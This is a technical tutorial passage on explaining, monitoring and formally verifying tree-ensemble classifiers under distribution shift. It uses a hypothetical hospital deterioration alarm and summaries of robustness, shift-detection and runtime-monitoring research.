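After the hospital moves the patient alarm to the lung ward, the alarm's explanations need checking as well as its accuracy. A stored explanation may come from an earlier version of the model, and the background data may still come from the old ward. The link between readings and risk may also have changed, so that a correct explanation of the alarm's output gives a wrong idea of what puts patients at risk.

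### Exact curves for an outdated relation

The alarm's curve for the oxygen drop D adds −0.2 when D is at most 4 points and 1.0 when it is larger, whoever the patients are, so it describes the model exactly after any shift. It would pass the faithfulness tests, because they compare explanations with the model's output and not with what happens to patients.

On the lung ward, however, early oxygen treatment has changed what a drop means. The curve raises the log-odds of deterioration by 1.2 when the drop exceeds 4 points. Among lung-ward patients with normal breathing, 7% deteriorate without a drop and 60% with one, a rise of 3.0 in log-odds. A doctor who reads the curve learns how the alarm works but underestimates the danger of a drop on this ward.

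A curve can also describe the model exactly in a range where few training data support it. If the hospital had trained the alarm on only the old ward's 100 patients, only five training cases would have had a breathing rate R above 30. With five patients and a risk near one half, the estimated log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.9, as large as the curve's step at 30. That step would affect a larger share of patients on the lung ward if a fifth of them breathe faster than 30 times a minute. The hospital can print the number of training cases in each range of a curve next to the share of current patients in that range.

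### Outdated background data

The alarm's SHAP values measure how far each curve is above or below its average over the background data, so a new mix of patients in that data changes every explanation even if the model stays the same. In the table, 30% of lung-ward patients have a breathing rate above 24 and up to 30, and 20% have a rate above 30.

| | Old ward as background | Lung ward as background |
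|---|---|---|
| Patients in the three ranges of R | 85%, 10%, 5% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Average of R's curve | −0.13 | 0.53 |
| Average score | −2.21 | −1.07 |
| Patient with R = 32, D = 5 | R 2.13, D 1.08 | R 1.47, D 0.60 |
| Patient with R = 27, D = 5 | R 1.23, D 1.08 | R 0.57, D 0.60 |

A small change in the mix hardly matters. If the old ward's shares became 85%, 12% and 3%, the average would be −0.15 and the patient with R = 32 would get 2.15 for breathing. This difference of 0.02 is smaller than the random error from using 100 background cases.

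The move to the lung ward lowers every patient's value for R by 0.66 and every value for D by 0.48. The difference between two patients on the same feature therefore stays the same, but the ranking of features for a single patient can change. For the patient with R = 27, breathing ranks first against the old ward, but oxygen ranks first against the lung ward.

Both rankings are correct, since each compares her with a different average patient. The old background is less useful to a lung doctor, because fast breathing stands out against it in half the patients on the ward. A stored explanation should include the date and source of its background data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't let users choose the background, which stays the training population until someone retrains the model or recalculates the row counts in its trees.

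### Old explanations and retrained models

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied how much explanations degrade when the data drift or the model changes, using a public set of card transactions. The model was an isolation forest, which finds unusual cases without using labels. It splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to any transaction that ends up alone after few splits. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four successive windows of 59,054 each.

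To test an explanation, he replaced its five top-ranked features with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the score. The average change was 3.49% in the first window and 3.17% in the fourth, so fidelity fell by 9.1%. The top-ranked features still mattered far more than random ones. Replacing the single top feature moved the score about 24 times as far as replacing a random one.

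Drift away from the training data probably did not cause the fall. A forest trained only on the fourth window also scored 5.6% lower there than on the first window, although its explanations could hardly be out of date on its own training data. Transactions in the first window may depend more on a few features. The top five features' share of importance fell from 18% to 17% over the four windows, which would lower the fidelity score even if every ranking were perfect.

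Ozechi also retrained the forest on all the data up to each window and tested the original forest's explanations on the new forest. Replacing the old top five features moved the new forest's score 72% to 77% as far as replacing its own top five. The old explanations were still about 14 to 16 times as effective as random choices. The gap between the old and new explanations did not widen over the four windows, and part of it may come from retraining itself, because isolation forests choose their splits at random. Ozechi does not report a comparison with a second forest trained on the original data with a new seed, which would have shown how large that part is.

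The study covers one isolation forest on one dataset, so its percentages do not apply to boosting. It does support recalculating explanations for current predictions whenever the model changes. The reasons for a past decision, however, must come from the model used to make it. A lender that refused an applicant last year therefore has to keep the model it used then, along with its background data.

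### Attributions that move when the decision does not

Explanations also vary without any shift. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) altered the inputs of XGBoost classifiers that detect phishing sites and network attacks. One of their attack methods estimates how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. XGBoost's output is flat between thresholds, so this method mostly fails and adds little more than random noise to the inputs. It still changed the classifiers' SHAP values, while hardly changing their decisions.

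The patient alarm can do the same. For a patient with D = 2, increasing R from 30 to 31 raises the score from −1.1 to −0.2, so the alarm stays silent, but the SHAP value of R rises from 1.23 to 2.13. If an altered input crosses no threshold in any tree, neither the score nor the SHAP values change.

Rajhans and Khawarev's stability index divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, so it measures how early the attributions start to change, not how much they change. Their results therefore do not show which kind of model has the larger changes in attributions. Before concluding that a new population caused an explanation to change, the hospital should measure how much SHAP values vary between repeated readings of the same stable patient.

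### Detecting a shift from SHAP values

Individual explanations may be unstable, but their distribution over many patients can still reveal a shift. This is useful before outcomes are known, when a team often cannot calculate accuracy (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*). In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) propose a detector that works as follows.

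1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the original population and for the new cases.
2. Label the first group 0 and the second group 1, and train a second classifier to tell them apart from their SHAP values alone.
3. Measure this classifier's AUC on cases it has not seen. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no difference.
4. If the AUC is clearly higher, inspect the second classifier to see which features' SHAP values have changed.

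The hospital should compute both sets of SHAP values with the same background data. With the old ward as background, R's values average 0 on the old ward and 0.66 on the lung ward. If each ward served as its own background, R's values would average 0 on both. A logistic regression, the detector in most of Mougan and colleagues' experiments, would then fail to separate the wards, because it can only separate groups whose averages differ.

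The theoretical case for the method starts from the proposition that whenever the distribution of a model's outputs changes, the distribution of its SHAP values changes too. This is because SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a fixed average, so two cases with different outputs must differ in at least one SHAP value.

SHAP values can also shift when the distribution of predictions stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds two features. The first feature lies between 0 and 1 in the training data and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data they swap ranges. The sums have the same distribution as before, so a chart of predictions shows no change, but the SHAP values of both features have shifted. This can't happen with the patient alarm, because its six combinations of readings have six different scores, so the distribution of scores determines the distribution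 of SHAP values. It can happen in a larger ensemble, where many combinations of readings can produce the same score.

SHAP values can also filter out irrelevant changes. If the hospital renumbers its rooms, a test on the raw records may detect a shift, but the SHAP value for room number stays zero if the model never uses that feature.

Mougan and colleagues tested XGBoost on synthetic data in which two features gradually became correlated, and on US income data in which a growing share of people came from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between the size of the shift and the strength of each method's signal.

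| Method | Features become correlated | Unseen group appears |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on SHAP values | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance between prediction distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on raw inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Separate test for each input | 0.01 | 0.99 |

On the synthetic data, SHAP values mostly outperform methods that monitor the inputs directly. Testing each feature separately fails there by design, because each feature's own distribution stays the same. The classifier on raw inputs may have failed for a similar reason. If it was a logistic regression, like the detector on SHAP values, it could not detect a change in the correlation between features that left their averages unchanged. On the income data, all five methods did about equally well. The correlations reported for these methods measure how steadily a signal grows with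 the shift, not how small a shift a method can detect.

In another test, the team trained XGBoost on 2014 incomes in California and applied the detector to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The detector indicated the most change in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth, and the least in California. Liu, Wang and colleagues attributed 89% of the accuracy XGBoost lost between California and Puerto Rico to concept shift, which a detector cannot measure without outcomes. The detector's warning was useful here, but it probably did not identify the main cause of the errors.

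### Attributing a change in predictions to subgroups

When the alarm sounds more often, staff will want to know which patients account for the increase. To answer this, *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) measures how the share of cases taking each branch of a tree has changed, then uses the Shapley rule to divide the change in the average prediction among those changes.

For a single tree, the division is complete. For example, a tree might test for fast breathing first, then test the fast breathers for an oxygen drop, and output 1 for an alarm if both are present. On the old ward, 15% of patients breathe fast and a third of those have a drop, so the alarm sounds for 5% of patients. On the lung ward, 50% breathe fast and 80% of those have a drop, so the alarm sounds for 40%.

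Changing the share of fast breathers first raises the alarm rate from 5% to 16.7%. Changing it second, after the share of fast breathers with an oxygen drop, raises the rate from 12% to 40%. The two increases average 19.8 percentage points. The other 15.2 points of the 35-point total rise come from oxygen drops becoming more common among fast breathers.

The result depends on the order of the tests. An equivalent tree that tests for the oxygen drop first would assign 26 points to the increase in the share of patients with a drop, and 9 to fast breathing becoming more common among those patients. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that each attribution depends on the other factors in the analysis, and recommend always presenting the full set.

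One tree's branch shares do not determine an ensemble's average prediction, so ShapShift calculates the ensemble's average within each leaf of that tree, before and after the shift. It treats any change in these leaf averages as one extra factor, called "unexplained". The method repeats the analysis for every tree and reports the result for the tree with the smallest unexplained share.

Across 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained share averaged below 6% for every type of model, including XGBoost with 100 trees of up to eight leaves. On a breast cancer dataset, the average XGBoost tree left 19.7% unexplained, while the best, the fourteenth, left 0.5%. Early trees generally did better, probably because later ones correct errors that affect fewer cases. Analysing the first 20 trees may therefore be enough.

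A small unexplained share can be misleading. It is a net figure, so a rise in one leaf's average prediction can cancel a fall in another's, and choosing the best of 100 trees makes such cancellation more likely. Bewley and colleagues also trained each model on data from both populations, whereas the hospital's alarm would not have been trained on data from the lung ward. The method doesn't use outcomes, so it cannot show whether the extra alarms are correct. It also cannot show why a subgroup has grown, which could be because patients are sicker or because measurements are taken differently.

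### Changes that the detectors miss

The next table shows which changes a hospital could detect with many patients but no outcomes. The SHAP detector is a logistic regression with fixed background data.

| Change | Each input separately | Scores | SHAP detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients breathe fast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same numbers of patients have each sign, but more have both | No | Yes | No |
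| Breathing rates already above 30 rise further | Yes | No | No |
| A feature that the alarm doesn't use changes | Yes | No | No |
| Risk changes at the same readings | No | No | No |

In the second row, all ten patients with an oxygen drop on the old ward also breathe fast, instead of only five, so the number of alarms doubles. Each feature's SHAP values keep the same distribution because the alarm's stumps contain no interactions, so a logistic regression detects no difference. The proposition guarantees that the joint distribution of the SHAP values has changed, but detecting the change requires a model that can use combinations of SHAP values, such as a small boosted ensemble.

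The third row results from flat extrapolation, which gives R the same SHAP value at every rate above 30. The SHAP detector therefore misses the patients furthest outside the training data, so the hospital still needs to test the raw readings.

A flu winter changes both the readings and the risk at given readings. The SHAP detector may respond to the larger number of patients breathing fast, but it cannot distinguish this label shift from covariate shift. It can also raise a warning when the model is still accurate. Comparing different months from the training period shows how high the detector's AUC gets in ordinary conditions, but even an unusually high AUC does not measure how much the model's accuracy has fallen.

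The hospital must collect outcomes to detect the change in the last row. With enough outcomes, it can train a second model on the new ward and compare the two models' SHAP values for the same patients. Mougan and colleagues did this with synthetic data in which the inputs, outcomes and predictions all kept the same distributions, and the SHAP values still differed.

A large change in risk may show up much sooner. On the lung ward, a tenth of patients have an oxygen drop but normal breathing, and the alarm predicts that 20% of them will deteriorate. If that prediction still holds, we would expect two of the first ten such patients to deteriorate, and the chance of six or more is less than 1%.

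## Proving limits on what the ensemble can output

Every test of the patient alarm so far has used a sample of patients or simulated readings, and a sample can miss a rare combination of readings that makes the alarm fail. Tree ensembles allow proofs that cover every input in a given range, because their score can take only finitely many values.

### Boxes with a constant score

The alarm's score is constant within each of its six cells. These scores run from −2.6 to 1.0, so the predicted probability always lies between 0.07 and 0.73. This bound shows that the alarm would never sound if the hospital set its threshold at a probability of 0.75.

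In a larger ensemble, each leaf covers a box defined by an interval for every feature. Where the boxes of leaves from each tree overlap, the overlap is a smaller box on which the ensemble's score is constant. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trees use two features, with two thresholds per feature, which makes nine boxes.

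The number of boxes depends heavily on the number of features. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth 4 has up to 3,000 thresholds. If these are spread evenly over two features, they form about 2.3 million boxes, which a computer can list. Over 20 features, they form about 4 × 10⁴³ boxes, which is too many to list.

### Worst cases for stumps

A sum of stumps can be bounded without listing every box. Suppose a patient's true readings are R = 23 and D = 3, and the breathing sensor can be wrong by up to 2 breaths per minute. The alarm receives a rate between 21 and 25. The highest value of R's curve in this range is 1.1, so the score rises from −2.6 to at most −2.0 + 1.1 − 0.2 = −1.1. The alarm sounds only above 0, so no error within this limit can set it off.

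When several readings may be wrong, we can find the worst value of each curve separately and add the results. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that this gives the exact worst case. For T stumps, it takes on the order of T log T steps, mostly to sort the thresholds, so a hospital could run the check for each patient at the bedside.

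If both of this patient's readings can be wrong by up to 1, the alarm still cannot sound. If both can be wrong by up to 2, the ensemble might receive R = 25 and D = 5, which give a score of 0.1 and set off the alarm. The abductive explanations described earlier are proofs of the same kind, except that the free features may take any value.

### Why deeper trees are harder

Deeper trees contain interactions between features, so we can't find the worst case one feature at a time. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether an ensemble's score can be positive is NP-complete. As with abductive explanations, no known algorithm is fast in every case, although checking a proposed input is quick.

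The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a tree ensemble. The task in 3-SAT is to find yes-or-no values that make every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree of depth 3 with a single path on which the clause is false. The leaf on that path has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has the value 1. With 13 clauses, the score is 13 if all are true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. A fast method for finding an input with a positive score would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

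Ensembles can be hard to verify even when their trees have depth 2. If each clause has two variables and its tree outputs 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, the score is the number of true clauses. Finding the largest possible score is NP-hard. A model with many pairwise tables can therefore be readable and still hard to verify.

### The question as an integer program

Solvers can still often handle the ensembles people train in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues write the question as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. As in the search for abductive explanations, each threshold becomes a yes-or-no variable, here 1 or 0. Each leaf also gets a variable. Exactly one leaf per tree must be active, and it must agree with the answers on its path.

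The alarm's program is short enough to write out. Let a be 1 if R is at most 24, b be 1 if R is at most 30, and c be 1 if D is at most 4. The score is then

1.0 − 1.5a − 0.9b − 1.2c, with a ≤ b.

The inequality is needed because a rate of at most 24 is also at most 30. For the patient with R = 23 and D = 3, if R can be off by up to 2 and D is exact, b and c must be 1, while a may be 0 or 1. The maximum is −1.1, as before.

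One can also find the smallest change in the readings that gives a score above 0. For this patient, both readings have to rise by just over 1.

### Faster bounds from overlapping leaves

A quicker method takes the highest leaf that the patient could reach in each tree and adds up these values. The result is never too low, but it can be much too high. Suppose a different version of the alarm has an intercept of −2.0 and these two trees of depth 2:

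| Readings | Tree A | Tree B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R above 24, D above 4 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| R above 24, D of 4 or less | +0.9 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| R of 24 or less, D above 4 | −0.3 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| R of 24 or less, D of 4 or less | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.5 |

With errors of up to 2 in both readings, the patient with R = 23 and D = 3 could fall in any of the four rows. The highest leaves are 1.6 and 1.2, so the quick bound is 0.8, which does not rule out an alarm. But tree A's highest leaf requires fast breathing and tree B's requires slow breathing, so no patient can reach both. The true maximum is −0.3, so the alarm cannot sound.

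Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, tighten the bound by checking which leaves can be reached together. If every two boxes in a set overlap, some point lies in all of them. This property, which circles lack, means it is enough to check leaves in pairs.

The algorithm merges the trees in small groups, finds the highest total leaf value that a single input could produce in each group, and adds these totals to get an upper bound on the ensemble's output. It can then merge the groups into larger ones, which tightens the bound but takes longer. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the user can stop at any time. On a boosted ensemble of 200 trees for recognising handwritten digits, the method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the integer program.

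*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents a search called Veritas that produces both an upper and a lower bound on the maximum score. If the upper bound is below the alarm threshold, the alarm provably cannot go off. Some input reaches the lower bound, so if that bound is above the threshold, the input is a counterexample. If the threshold lies between the bounds, it is still unknown whether the alarm can go off. In tests on ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths of 3 to 8, Veritas was faster than the merging method in 98% of cases.

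Vidal and Ferry distinguish auditing, which looks for violations, from verification, which rules them out. A hospital that tries a million altered readings without setting off the alarm has audited the alarm but not verified it, because an untried reading could still set it off.

The same search can compare an ensemble with a simple tree that doctors already trust, as *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes. Suppose the trusted tree gives a score of 0.5 if R is above 24 and D is above 4, and −1.5 otherwise. The original alarm's score differs from the tree's by at most 1.3, and this largest difference occurs for patients who breathe faster than 30 times a minute without an oxygen drop. Doctors could then review how the alarm treats these patients.

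### How large a model can be verified

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) solved Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program with an open-source solver on six datasets. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. In random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9, the time rose steeply with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth as many trees made verification 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

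Boosted trees took about a tenth as long to verify as ordinary random forests. Part of this difference may come from model size, because Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each method.

Naik and colleagues ask how many boxes are sensitive to chosen features, which is harder than finding one bad case. A box is sensitive if moving only those features across at most a set number of thresholds can change the score by more than a set gap. In the original alarm, moving R across the threshold at 24 changes the score by 1.5, and moving R across 30 changes the score by 0.9. With a gap of 1.0 and at most one threshold crossing, four of the six boxes are sensitive to R.

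Their tool estimates this count to within 10%, with 90% confidence. On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6, it finished 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting program. The count gives every box the same weight, regardless of its width or how many patients it contains, so a hospital could not read it as the share of patients affected.

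### Training for the worst case

Verification often shows that an ordinary ensemble is fragile. On a digit-recognition task, Kantchelian and colleagues found that boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool of all the models they compared, although the trees were competitively accurate.

Andriushchenko and Hein reduce this fragility by choosing each split according to its worst-case loss. Suppose a split on R at 24 classifies all 100 training patients correctly, but a sensor error could move 30 of them across the threshold. A split on D at 4 misclassifies 10 patients, and sensor errors could move 5 more to the wrong side. If we count misclassified patients in place of the loss, ordinary training selects the split on R because it misclassifies 0 rather than 10, while robust training selects the split on D because its worst case is 15 rather than 30.

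For each possible threshold, the algorithm treats every training case within the error range as if it fell on the side that increases the loss. It then chooses the threshold and leaf values with the lowest total loss. The calculation is exact for stumps. For deeper trees, the algorithm uses the quick tree-by-tree bound and prunes splits that don't reduce it. Training time can grow with the square of the number of cases.

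The table gives results for trees of depth 4. The worst-case error is the share of test cases that the model gets wrong or could get wrong because of a measurement error within the allowed range. That range is a fraction of each feature's full scale.

| Dataset | Allowed error | Ordinary trees, error | Ordinary trees, worst case | Robust trees, error | Robust trees, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
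| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 81.0% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% | 27.3% | 35.7% |
| RNA (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 3.4% | 37.6% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Average of eight datasets | | 5.5% | 61.4% | 7.0% | 12.8% |

Robust training raised ordinary error by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but error didn't rise on the breast cancer data and doubled on the RNA data. Five of the eight datasets contain images, so the average may not apply to hospital records.

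Robust stumps had an average error of 8.5% and a worst-case error of 15.4%. Deeper trees were better on both measures, even though stumps allow exact proofs. Robust training also made the quick bound more accurate, so that it overestimated the worst-case error by at most 0.5 points for robust trees, but by up to 10.4 points for ordinary ones.

Later work has mainly made robust training faster or extended it to other kinds of trees. Groot chooses robust splits for random forests with little extra work. Gerlach and colleagues trained Groot forests in 0.4 to 3.2 seconds, while Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes. The two methods' worst-case accuracy differed by at most three points on any dataset. On card fraud data, very small changes to the inputs reduced the accuracy of ordinary boosted trees from 76% to 3%, but a Groot forest only fell from 77%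 to 76%. However, Groot forests take longer to verify than boosted trees.

Vidal and Ferry describe two further advances for single trees. One uses an exact solver to find the best possible robust tree. The other makes a finished tree more robust by changing only the labels of its leaves.

A robust model can still be useless. An alarm that never sounds is perfectly robust because no sensor error can change its output. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models for card fraud gained robustness by mostly predicting the more common outcome. The hospital should therefore check how many deteriorations a robust alarm catches before looking at its worst-case error.

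### Glitches

A small change in a reading should sometimes change the decision, since every alarm has to switch on at some reading. An alarm that switches on, off and on again as one reading rises slightly is harder to justify. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such an abrupt change and reversal a glitch.

Their definition uses three inputs that differ in only one feature, with values x⁻ < x < x⁺. The output f at x must be either higher than at both neighbours or lower than at both. The size of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points:

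min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ − x⁻).

Suppose training added two stumps to the alarm, one that subtracts 0.6 if R is above 26 and one that adds 0.6 if R is above 27. A patient with D = 5 would score 0.1 at R = 26, −0.5 at 26.5, and 0.1 again just above 27. The alarm would sound, stop and sound again as R rose by about one breath per minute. The size of this glitch is about 0.6 per breath.

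A reviewer can find such dips in a sum of stumps by looking at each feature's curve. A model that only rises or only falls with a feature, for example because of a monotonicity constraint, has no glitches in that feature. Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch requires thresholds from two different trees, but a single tree that tests the same feature twice can also produce one.

For deeper ensembles, an integer program can search for glitches using three copies of the variables, one for each input. It requires that the inputs differ in only one feature, and that the decision changes from the first input to the second and changes back at the third. Finding a glitch above a given size is provably NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than 4.

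Search time varied greatly between models. When the team fixed the feature and the minimum glitch size, the average search took less than a second for 5 of 15 models and more than half an hour for the slowest. When they searched for the largest glitch in any feature, the search reached its 5,000-second limit for 5 models, though it returned the best glitch found by then. The team reports that the search can usually handle up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half.

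All 15 models had glitches. Across the models, the searches found glitches in 771 of 1,061 features, or 73%. But the minimum glitch size was only 0.001 on features scaled from 0 to 1, so a wide, shallow dip could also count if it changed the decision. The searches also covered all possible inputs, including combinations that may never occur.

Glitches were much rarer near real cases. One model, trained on the public dataset ijcnn1, had a glitch somewhere for 12 of its 22 features, but the team found 34 glitches around 2,200 test cases. Three of the ten models in this part of the study had none near the test cases.

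Some glitches are still clearly wrong. In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, the predicted chance of malignancy fell and then rose again as the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from regions with little training data, but have not tested this.

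### Errors that a proof does not cover

A proof holds only for the range of errors it assumes. The random sensor noise considered earlier had a standard deviation of 2 breaths per minute. If that noise follows a normal distribution, a proof for errors of up to 2 breaths per minute covers 68% of readings, and one for errors of up to 4 covers 95%.

A faulty sensor can produce errors larger than any range the hospital could reasonably choose for a proof. For a reading of R = 32 and D = 2, the hospital can prove that the alarm would stay silent even if D were off by up to 2 points. If the sensor is loose and the true drop is 5, the alarm should have sounded, but the hospital would not learn this from the proof, which covers only errors of up to 2 points.

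The range must also fit the feature the model uses. D is the difference between two oxygen readings, so if each reading can be wrong by 1 point, D can be wrong by 2. A proof that allows an error of only 1 in D would overstate the model's robustness. For more complicated engineered features, someone has to work out how errors in the raw data affect the feature before verification starts.

The proof does not cover errors in the training labels. If missed deteriorations in the records make the alarm's scores too low, the limits on those scores are just as easy to prove. The same is true when treatment changes the link between readings and risk. For a lung-ward patient with R = 20 and D = 6, the hospital can prove that the alarm stays silent even if the breathing rate is wrong by 4, although 60% of such patients deteriorate.

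## Using the classifier as a monitor in a safety-critical system

Even a verified alarm can stay silent for a patient who is likely to deteriorate, so the hospital has to build safeguards around the classifier and decide what staff do when one of them triggers. For the patient alarm, each set of readings could pass through these parts:

1. A range check rejects missing or impossible readings, gives its own warning for a breathing rate R of 0, and confirms that the hospital has approved the alarm for this ward.
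2. An out-of-distribution check compares the readings with the training data and marks the score as poorly supported if few training patients had similar ones.
3. The classifier computes the score.
4. A threshold turns the score into an alarm or no alarm.
5. A fallback takes over when a check fails. Nurses might measure the patient by hand every half hour and call a doctor according to a fixed rule.
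6. A log stores the readings, the results of the checks, the score, each feature's contribution and what staff did.

One line of the log can fully explain a prediction by the three-stump alarm: intercept −2.0, breathing +2.0, oxygen +1.0. For a 200-tree model like the one in Krishnamoorthy's example, a readable log can hold only a summary, such as SHAP values, so the hospital also has to keep the exact version of the model. Detectors of shifts in SHAP values need data from many patients at once, so they would run separately, perhaps weekly.

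### What the checks cost

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts runtime checks by the threat they address. Operational design domain checks test whether the system is working in the conditions it was designed for. Out-of-distribution checks look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope checks examine the model's internals or output for signs that a particular prediction is wrong. For a tree ensemble, a model-scope check might flag patients on whom several retrained versions disagree.

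The team tried all three checks on a neural network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The design-domain check used the aircraft's position and angle, and the out-of-distribution check used four image properties, such as brightness. The model-scope check compared values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections. The table gives shares of all images. Its last column, which is not from the paper, shows how many errors would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

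| Checks in use | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the checks roughly halved the remaining errors, from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but they also rejected about 39% of the images the network got right (31.1% of all images). Dario and colleagues write that false alarms often offset the gains in safety, and consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use. On these images, only the model-scope check was much better than random rejection at picking out errors.

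The out-of-distribution check did better on corrupted images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images and the check rejected all of them, which is reasonable at that error rate. The model-scope check caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points of error. In strong fog, the out-of-distribution check was too cautious, rejecting about 95% of images although the network was right on 71%.

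Suppose a hospital uses a boosted tree classifier with 20 independent features as a patient alarm, and an out-of-distribution check flags the most unusual 1% of values for each feature. The check will flag about 18% of ordinary patients. It will also flag many of the sickest patients, because values such as a breathing rate of 45 are rare in the training data. The hospital should therefore use a failed check to request a manual examination, never to suppress an alarm.

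### Why most alarms are false

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 time windows, and a patient deteriorates in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90% of the real events (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the uneventful windows (its specificity). It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90%, after a shift |
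|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 0.9% |

If each window lasts an hour, 100,000 windows cover about 208 days on a ward with 20 beds. Staff would hear 24 alarms a day, with a real one every two to three days. After the shift, the seemingly small fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would double the alarms to 48 a day for the same number of real events.

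For half the alarms to be real, specificity would have to reach 99.91%. Adding a second test is often an easier way to raise the share of real alarms. If a nurse's examination also had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, 81 real alarms and 250 false ones would remain, so about a quarter would be real. The examination would also miss nine events that the monitor caught. If both tests respond to the same loose sensor, their errors are not independent and the gain is smaller.

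AUC hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the event is. In an extreme case, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses ten features inside a language model to monitor which name the model will predict, and each reaches an AUC of 1.00 on 50 positive and 200 negative prompts. The paper calls this the best case, since the test data match the training data. But a monitor with no false alarms on 200 negative prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. If one window in every 1,000 contained an event, that rate would produce about 15 false alarms for each real event.

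### Setting the threshold

*From Correlation to Cause* then chooses a threshold by calculating the expected cost per 1,000 queries under stated assumptions. The same reasoning gives a rule for the patient alarm. Suppose a missed deterioration causes a loss M and a false alarm causes a loss F. If the predicted probability of deterioration, p, is correct, sounding the alarm has the lower expected loss when p is above F/(F + M).

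The alarm's threshold of 0.5 is appropriate only if a missed deterioration is no worse than a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. On the old ward of 100 patients, the alarm sounds for five patients and catches three of the 12 who deteriorate. A threshold of 0.15 is appropriate if a miss is 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The alarm would then sound for 20 patients and catch six or seven of the 12, with 13 or 14 false alarms instead of two.

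The rule assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. If staff start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, each additional false alarm also slows their response to real ones. The hospital can measure response times during a trial and raise the threshold if they get longer.

### From a warning to a response

A warning that the patient population has changed doesn't tell anyone whether to adjust the intercept, retrain the model or switch it off. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, tie the response to a limit on the current error rate. Their system draws a small random sample of recent cases, obtains the true outcomes, and computes

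U = observed error rate + margin,

where the margin shrinks as the sample grows. While U stays below a tolerated level, the system keeps running and makes only cheap corrections. If U exceeds that level, the system hands decisions to people and prepares a stronger response, such as returning to an earlier model or retraining. A waiting period between major changes keeps it from retraining constantly.

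For a single check with 95% confidence, a standard margin is √(ln 20/(2n)), or 0.12 for n = 100 outcomes. Lamaakal and colleagues need a larger margin because theirs has to hold at every check. Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 20%. On the lung ward the alarm is wrong for 27% of patients, so with the single-check margin and 100 outcomes, U would be about 39% and the fallback would start. On the old ward the alarm is wrong for only 11%, but U would still be 23%, and the hospital would switch off a working alarm. U would fall just below 20% after about 200 outcomes.

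The sample has to include patients for whom the alarm did not sound. If staff follow up only the alarms, they learn nothing about missed deteriorations. With about 240 outcomes, even an alarm that never sounds would pass this test on the old ward, so the hospital should set a separate limit on the share of deteriorations missed. In tests on image collections and simulated data, Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no violations of the limit and quick recovery after shifts. Hospital outcomes would be a harder test because records contain wrong labels.

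### Wrong reasons found before use

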